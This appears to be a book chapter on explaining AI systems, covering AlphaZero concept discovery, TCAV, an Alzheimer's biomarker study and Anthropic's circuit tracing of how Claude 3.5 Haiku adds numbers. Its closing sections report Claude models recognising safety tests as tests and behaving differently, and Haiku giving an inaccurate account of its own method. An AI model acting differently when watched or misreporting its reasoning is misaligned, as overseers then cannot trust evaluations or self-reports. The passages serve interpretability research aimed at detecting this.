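In the invented refusal, even a competent person could easily misread the contribution of missed payments. Removing the applicant's two missed payments would add 1.8 points, but the table lists their contribution as −1.35. This is because the table compares the applicant with someone who has half a missed payment, so it counts only the 1.5 above that. A developer who took 1.35 as the number of points the applicant would regain would misjudge which applicants were close to approval, and a clerk who relied on the developer would pass the error on.

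### Role and expertise

The four texts above each assume a typical reader. Harini Suresh and colleagues argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) that this assumption is too coarse. Researchers had usually sorted audiences by role, such as developer or regulator, or by expertise, such as expert or novice. Both kinds of label mix up what people know with what they need.

Suresh and colleagues describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (learned through study), instrumental (knowing how to use something) or personal (learned through experience). People can have each kind about machine learning, the field the data come from, and the wider setting in which the system operates. They divide needs into broad goals, such as contesting a decision, and the smaller tasks that serve them, such as finding out which features the model used.

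An applicant who is a statistician has the same goal as any other applicant, but could read the developer's table and might find the letter evasive. Two clerks may need different notes if one has spent twenty years in lending and the other started last week. A regulator's office will include lawyers who have never trained a model, as well as data scientists unfamiliar with the Consumer Credit Directive.

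The framework also captures knowledge that a single scale from novice to expert misses. The applicant would be at the bottom of such a scale, yet may be the only person who knows that a bank error caused both missed payments. The developer cannot learn this from the data. The letter has to state the missed payments clearly enough for the applicant to recognise the mistake, and the applicant's reply has to reach someone at the lender with the authority to act on it.

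The lender would find it hard to sort thousands of strangers by what they know. It could instead send everyone the short letter and offer the table on request. The CJEU's ruling does not prevent this, because the court held that a complex formula is not enough as an explanation but did not forbid companies to add one.

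## Chess ideas taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

A regulator who reads a lender's formula is checking whether the model is good. Someone who wants insight assumes the model is good and hopes an explanation will teach them something about the subject. Samek and Müller think linear models dominated the sciences for so long because of this need for insight, since anyone can read a pattern off a linear model's weights.

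Games are a natural place to look for this kind of insight because the best programs play far better than any person. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game decided by what one expert called "not a human move". AlphaGo's output included no explanation of the move, and people understood it only from how the game continued.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so its ideas may differ from human ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such ideas and teach them to some of the world's best players.

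### An idea as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore promising moves, the replies to them, and so on, before the program chooses a move.

For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of activations. A concept vector is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. Geometrically, the vector is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the position's activations lie in that direction. Schut and colleagues accept that they will miss any concept the network does not represent as a direction.

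They found each vector by comparing lines of play, which are sequences of moves and replies. For a given position, they took the line that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that its search had also explored. They ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. Then they looked for a vector that scored the better line at least as high as the worse one at every step:

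$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \;\geq\; v^\top z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,\; j \leq \tilde{T}$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the better line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ is the list for a worse line that branches off at move $j$. $T$ is the length of the better line, and $\tilde{T}$ is the last move at which a worse line may branch off. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it sets most of them to zero, so the vector contains as little irrelevant information as possible. If the better line is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

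A toy layer with three activations shows how this works.

| | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, −1 |
| After two moves | 4, 0, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, −3, 1 |

Suppose the better line must score at least 1 higher than the worse line each time, since without a margin a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition. Only the first activation is higher in the better line both times. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives the better line 1.5 against 0.5 and then 2 against 1, and no vector with a smaller total weight meets the condition. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, so a single pair of lines leaves a huge number of candidate vectors. Adding worse lines that branch off at different moves rules some of them out.

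### Two filters

Most vectors found in this way are useless for teaching. Some apply to only one position, and others represent things that every strong player knows. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues had already reported finding many human concepts in the network's activations, even though the network had learned without human games.

Schut and colleagues therefore began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. An idea that explains the stronger version's choices in these positions is probably complex and learned late in training.

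The researchers then checked whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training on any positions from a stronger player's games might help, so for comparison they also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on the concept improved more, even when tested on random positions. Filtering the concepts by whether a student could learn them removed 97.6% of them.

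The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection of activations. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from $k$ directions of either set and compared the errors:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

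The $u_i$ are the basic directions, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the amounts of each that give the best fit. A concept passed this filter if AlphaZero's directions fitted it better for every $k$ tested. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

There was some reason to expect new concepts in these layers. In one of them, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, even though the human positions were just as varied to begin with. But the novelty score compares a vector with a sample of games, so it can't establish that nobody has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues also concede that a concept may be new only in the kind of position where it applies.

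### Four grandmasters

Four players took part, all from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, and in each puzzle the player had to find the best move in a given position.

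In the first phase, the players spent two hours solving puzzles without help. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, which included the moves it predicted would come next. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

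| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The published gain for the fourth player is 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this split must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero. It is probably not just luck, but the evidence is much weaker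 than the published figure implies.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The researchers compared the student network with one that studied random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Spending an hour on any of AlphaZero's stranger moves might have helped the players as much, by teaching them to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas. There were also only four puzzles per concept, so the second set could have been easier by chance.

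A chess blogger raises a different doubt in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Strong players often see a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. If so, the grandmasters' mistakes came from weaker calculation, and there may have been no missing concept to teach.

The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who was right to disagree would still lose the point. One grandmaster did object to a move that AlphaZero recommended. No one measured whether the four players won more games afterwards. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair. It shows that these players could study AlphaZero's solutions and then choose its moves more often in positions they had not seen, but it leaves open whether they did so because they had learned the particular concepts.

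### Puzzles in place of words

The researchers never told the players what concept a puzzle illustrated, because they had no names for the concepts. Any description in ordinary language would have used words for ideas that chess players already have, making a new idea sound familiar.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and bishop worth 6 in total. The sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn on h6 exposes Black's king, but it would lose if the pawn had not moved.

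In another puzzle for the same concept, which looks quite different, White makes a quiet queen move and plans to sacrifice a pawn from in front of its own king later. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". This player matched AlphaZero on none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and on two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. As best they can describe it, the plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They also drew a graph relating the concept to named ones, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. Neither the description nor the graph would be much help to someone who wanted to play like AlphaZero.

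The explanation was only a handful of examples, but the concept is at a high level of abstraction because it concerns a plan lasting many moves. The drawback is that setting more puzzles is the only way to compare the player's idea with the one in the network.

Puzzles were also an unusually suitable form of explanation for grandmasters. Chess players routinely train on sets of puzzles that share a theme, and a grandmaster can see why a quiet bishop move matters ten moves later. A beginner who studied the same solutions would probably learn only the moves, without understanding the reasons for them. Schut and colleagues expect that other audiences might need other ways of teaching.

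### TCAV starts from concepts that people already have

Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, had earlier helped develop TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). TCAV also represents a concept as a direction in a network's activations, but the user chooses the concept at the start.

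Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations in one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped pictures.

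TCAV then measures what happens to the "zebra" score if the activations of a zebra picture move slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations for picture $x$, and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for "zebra". If $S(x)$ is positive, a little more "stripedness" makes "zebra" more likely. A TCAV score of 0.9 would mean that $S(x)$ is positive for 90% of the zebra pictures. The score is a global explanation because it summarizes all of those pictures.

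Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In their tests, stripes were relevant to the label "zebra" and red was relevant to "fire engine". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", the sort of bias a user would want to find.

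The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to find their own mistakes, whereas in TCAV's medical example, a doctor who knew the right answer used the explanation to find the model's mistake. The model was a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. TCAV showed that when the network graded a case as mild, it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more serious grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate. After seeing these results, the doctor wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for mild cases.

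TCAV could not have replaced the search for new chess concepts, because the user must first supply examples of the concept. But Kim and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that explanations of a superhuman network might help people improve, and that someone might find ways to identify concepts automatically.

### A hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) attempts the same thing in science. It is the work of Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and Prima Mente, which develops AI models for biology. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, processes the short fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. It learned from DNA sequences and from methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags attached to the DNA. According to the trade publication GEN, Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease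 with an 89% success rate, which suggested that it may have found something worth knowing.

Researchers at Prima Mente used Pleiades to build an Alzheimer's classifier from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. To find out what the classifier relied on, they first trained simple models, called probes, to recover known properties of a fragment from the activations. Methylation and fragment length were both easy to recover. But a network may contain information that it does not use, so they then split the activations into internal features, found without labels, and calculated how much each contributed to the classification. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

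The team had not expected this. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, and although cancer researchers already use fragment length, nobody had applied it systematically to Alzheimer's. The explanation led the team to hypothesize that DNA fragments in blood differ in length between people with and without the disease, a hypothesis they could test without Pleiades.

To test it, they built a logistic regression that used only fragment lengths. They calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA. That gave 2,478 candidate measures for just 81 people, so some were bound to look useful by chance. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamples. They then tested the model on 25 people from a separate group, and built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell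 types the fragments came from. The scores are AUC, as for the pneumonia model, where guessing scores 0.5.

| What the model used | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the other two on their own may not have. With only 25 people, the intervals are too wide to show whether length is the better signal. The researchers also tested their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. The pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's, or it may just not carry over to a different set of samples. Goodfire wrote in January 2026 that tests on larger groups were under way.

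### From the model to the world

Samek and Müller tell the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Hans was right about 90% of the time because he picked up the answer from the questioner's reactions. Anyone who had studied Hans to learn about arithmetic would instead have learned how the questioners reacted.

The same objection applies to every attempt to learn from a model. An explanation is evidence about the world only if the model succeeds by using something that is true of the world. If the model relies on a coincidence in its data, a faithful explanation will describe that coincidence. The objection is easiest to answer in chess, because AlphaZero trained on the real game, whose rules are completely known, and anyone who doubts one of its moves can play the position out. Schut and colleagues vetted their puzzles this way, using AlphaZero's games against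 itself.

A correct idea from AlphaZero may still be bad advice for a human player. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero searches for the best possible play, whereas people also exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time. A queen sacrifice that wins with perfect follow-up might well lose for a player who cannot find the next ten moves.

The gap is much wider with blood samples. Fragment length might reflect the disease or some other difference between the patients and the healthy people, such as how their blood was collected or processed. Goodfire says that interpretability cannot distinguish these possibilities. Testing on the separate group of 25 makes a flaw specific to the first collection less likely, but it cannot rule out a flaw that both collections share.

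Even if the link is real, it does not show what causes what, so it could mislead anyone who acted on it, like the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records. The lengths of fragments in blood partly reflect how cells die, so unusual lengths may be a by-product of Alzheimer's. A blood test could still rely on a by-product if it also accompanies the disease in other hospitals and populations. But a researcher looking for a treatment would need to know what damages the cells, and that requires laboratory experiments that the Goodfire study did not include.

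## How a language model adds 36 and 59: the same sum at several levels

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that trace how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When Prima Mente's researchers studied their Alzheimer's classifier, nobody could say in advance what a correct explanation would look like, but everybody knows the answer to this sum and most people know a way to get it. So if an explanation of how a machine does the sum is surprising, the surprise is about the machine or the method of explaining it, not about arithmetic.

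### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr explained his levels of analysis using addition on a supermarket cash register. The top level is what a system computes and why. The register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not change the bill. The middle level is the procedure, such as adding the units first and carrying to the tens. The bottom level is the physical parts, which might be metal wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register without sharing any of its parts.

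The levels are only loosely connected. Many procedures add correctly, and many kinds of machine can carry out each one, so someone who knows that a device adds still has to find out which procedure it uses and how the device carries it out.

The philosopher Carlos Zednik proposed using Marr's levels for AI in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). He matches each level to a kind of question and to the people likely to ask it. People who operate a system mostly ask what it is doing, and people affected by it ask why. Both groups need an answer at the top level. Developers ask how the system works and where in it something happens, because they have to change it.

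| Level | Cash register | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is computed, and why | The total of the prices | The sum of 36 and 59 | What is it doing, and why is 95 right? |
| Procedure | Add the units, carry, add the tens | Estimate the rough size and separately fix the last digit | How does it get to 95? |
| Parts | Wheels or transistors | Internal features and their connections | Where could someone change the result? |

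The levels are less clear-cut for a network than for a cash register. An internal feature has further levels below it, down to single weights and the chips that store them, because it is not a physical part like a wheel. The top level is also debatable, since Anthropic trained Haiku to continue text, and it learned to add because sums occur in text.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and describes two parallel paths. On the first, features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for numbers ending in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

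Neither path is enough on its own, but together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5 (the next candidates are 85 and 105). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, has a fuller diagram that also includes a path of medium precision between these two.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions, here $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$ for digits $a$ and $b$. It follows that

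$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose that each digit adds a fixed amount to a feature's input, and that the feature is active whenever the total, including a constant, is positive. To detect sums of 5, it must have a positive total for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same amounts, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to that pair. A single feature can, however, detect one particular pair. If a 6 contributes 1, a 9 contributes 1 and the constant is −1.5, the total is positive only when both digits are present. The model can therefore recognise pairs first and combine them afterwards. The researchers found that features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the feature for 6 + 9, the one for 7 + 8, and so on.

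Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature was active. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal stripes, and one that depends on last digits as a grid. For these sums, the plots completely describe what each feature responds to.

Some of the same features are also active in text that contains no written sum. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a list of scientific references, at volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped this feature for the one that handles 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes that began at minute 6 had to end at minute 45. The model handles arithmetic,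 references and astronomy partly in the same way, although someone who looked only at the task would probably put them in separate categories.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The traced paths do not show this schoolbook method. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method here.

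The account describes a procedure that produces 95, and a pupil learning addition would get more from it than from a list of features. It is wrong only as a description of what Haiku did. A reader who knew the task and the answer, but not the activations, would have no reason to doubt it.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, which people wrote about their own methods. It learned to do them because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation. Anthropic compares this to people, who do not know all the details of how their own brains work. This is only one exchange, but other researchers have tested models' self-reports much more widely.

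### How the researchers drew the diagram

Each layer of a model like Haiku has two main parts. Attention moves information from one piece of the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each piece. The units in an MLP are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units.

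Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs. The largest version had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on average at any piece of text. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \big\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_i^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

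Here $y^\ell$ is the real output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation. The second term penalizes using many features at once, where $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $\|W_i^\ell\|$ measures the size of its output weights. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they are active. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for fewer active features, and $c$ controls how soon the penalty levels off.

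This network is a surrogate, like the simple model that LIME fits near one photograph, but it imitates Haiku's internal computation as well as its answers. Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers correct it for one prompt at a time. They add an error term wherever the network differs from Haiku and copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine where information moves. The corrected network then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

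With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to feature $t$, then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. Suppose that the feature for "sum ends in 5" receives input from the 6 + 9 feature, with activation 2 and weight 1.5, from a second feature, with activation 4 and weight 0.25, and from an error term of −0.5. The contributions are 3, 1 and −0.5, for a total of 3.5. The 6 + 9 feature clearly matters most, so it gets the strongest arrow. The researchers call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

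Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain. The researchers then read examples of text that activate each feature, label it, and group features that have similar roles. They do the grouping by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. They also leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that mark the prompt as a maths problem.

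The simple two-path diagram results from all these choices. Lindsey and colleagues call such diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They say the raw graphs were not particularly useful until they built an interactive viewer. With it, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two.

### Testing the diagram on the real model

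The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the activations in Haiku itself. They typically reversed the sign of a group of features and watched what happened to later features and the answer.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, most of the last-digit path became inactive and the model confidently answered 98, the answer it would give if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

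An answer of 98 doesn't rule out the schoolbook method either, because 9 + 9 also carries a one. Better evidence against it is that the rough-size path mostly kept working, including the features for a sum near 92, when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. When they suppressed the rough-size features instead, the last-digit path kept working. In the schoolbook method, the tens depend on the result of adding the units, whereas these two paths seem to run largely independently. Carrying could still happen somewhere the researchers did not trace.

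The tests are also coarser than the diagram. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported results for the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They could predict a change's effects on layers shortly after it reasonably well, but their predictions were much less accurate for layers much further on.

### What the diagram leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

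The error terms are one reason, because they affect other parts of the graph but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one test, the model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. The researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request, because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. Without the error terms, the imitation often gives a different answer from the original. The best imitation of a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next piece of text as the original in only 50% of cases, on prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions.

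The graphs' largest omission is attention. They use the model's attention patterns but do not explain them. When the researchers gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. According to Anthropic's list of its research, a method published in July 2025 explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds this information to the graphs.

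A graph also shows only active features, but a model may give an answer because a feature stayed inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer. They are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer about somebody, a researcher would need to know why these features were inactive, but the graph would not show them.

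The features may also be at the wrong level of abstraction. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word occurs. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. Grouping features by hand hides this problem, but then the researcher partly determines the explanation's level of abstraction.

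Labelling features is difficult even for arithmetic. The researchers at first relied on text examples alone and thought a feature for 6 + 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake only when they used plots of all 10,000 sums. They had no such plots for non-arithmetic features, such as those about refusing a request, and they expect their labels for those features to be worse.

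### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Better tools might eventually solve all these problems, but they might not solve the one that Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raised in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether researchers' tests would single out one explanation even if applied perfectly. They chose networks small enough to check the possible explanations systematically.

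Their main example is a neural network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1, check whether only B is 1, and accept either.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
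|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the last column, but through different steps. An explanation at Marr's middle level has to identify the steps the network takes, and one at the bottom level has to locate those steps in the network.

One common way to explain how a network computes something is to first find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what each unit in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations.

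Other researchers start with a procedure and look for places in the network that behave like its steps. To test a match, they change the value of a step and check whether the network's output changes as the procedure predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two procedures for XOR. Both passed the test perfectly, and there were a total of 159 different ways to match them to the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but this effect levelled off after four tasks. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

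Marr's levels do not remove the conflict, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Explanations at different levels can easily both be true, as "it adds" and "it fixes the last digit separately" are.

### Does there have to be one true explanation?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist could say that an explanation only has to predict what the network will do and let people control it, so having several good ones is no problem. They point out that physicists already accept two versions of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

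Someone who wants a single explanation could make the tests stricter. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one in these experiments, and it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit. A more promising rule would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, giving a causal reason for ignoring any part it leaves out. Another option is to require an explanation to pass many different kinds of test.

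Some of the conflict may also be less serious than it appears from the numbers. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different parts of the network. But a network with more units than it needs may contain several working copies of the procedure, and a list of all of them would then be correct. Lindsey and colleagues found that parallel mechanisms were the norm in Haiku. Redundancy can't explain all of the conflict, though, because many of the conflicting interpretations were of the same circuit.

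It is also unclear how far the result applies to large language models, which learn far more than XOR. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. I agree, since the numbers rose with size in every comparison they made except the one with extra tasks.

The sum of 36 and 59 can also be described in a second way. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who started from how language models represent numbers and found that they encode a number's size together with its position in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, like hands on several clocks. Adding is then like turning the hands. A number's position in a cycle of 10 is its last digit, and Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the same method. They concede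 that these features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. Size and last digit are partly separate in both descriptions, and the interventions support this separation, so it is a safer conclusion than any particular box in the diagram.

### Activations described in words

By 2026, researchers were also training language models to do some of the work of interpreting activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. Anthropic says that the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve along with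 the reconstruction.

The descriptions helped Anthropic check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They showed cases where the model represented internally that it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. A specialist would have needed much longer to read an attribution graph than a sentence.

But a sentence is also easier to believe. The training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the pair could reconstruct well using wording that gives the second copy the right information but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions nevertheless become more informative during training, which is a reason to use them as leads while still checking them independently.

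Such a description might show that the activations contain a rough estimate of the sum, but unlike a graph, it would not show how the model got the estimate or whether the answer depended on it. Anthropic had published a related method in December 2025, Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

Another approach also uses features, but at a higher level. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an early experiment that averages the activations over a whole reply before looking for features. In one example, a model said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, when the right answer is 88. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature from the averaged activations concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

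The researchers then used another language model as a judge, and the better level depended on its task. The judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a reply 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right reply from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often preserve specific words.

### Useful or complete

The original aim of this research was to understand every mechanism in a network. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up that aim in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues say they now try to solve specific safety problems directly and measure their progress with experiments.

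Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic that did not require a diagram of the network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. This difference is a direction, much like the concept vectors from AlphaZero. Subtracting it made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, so the tests became informative again.

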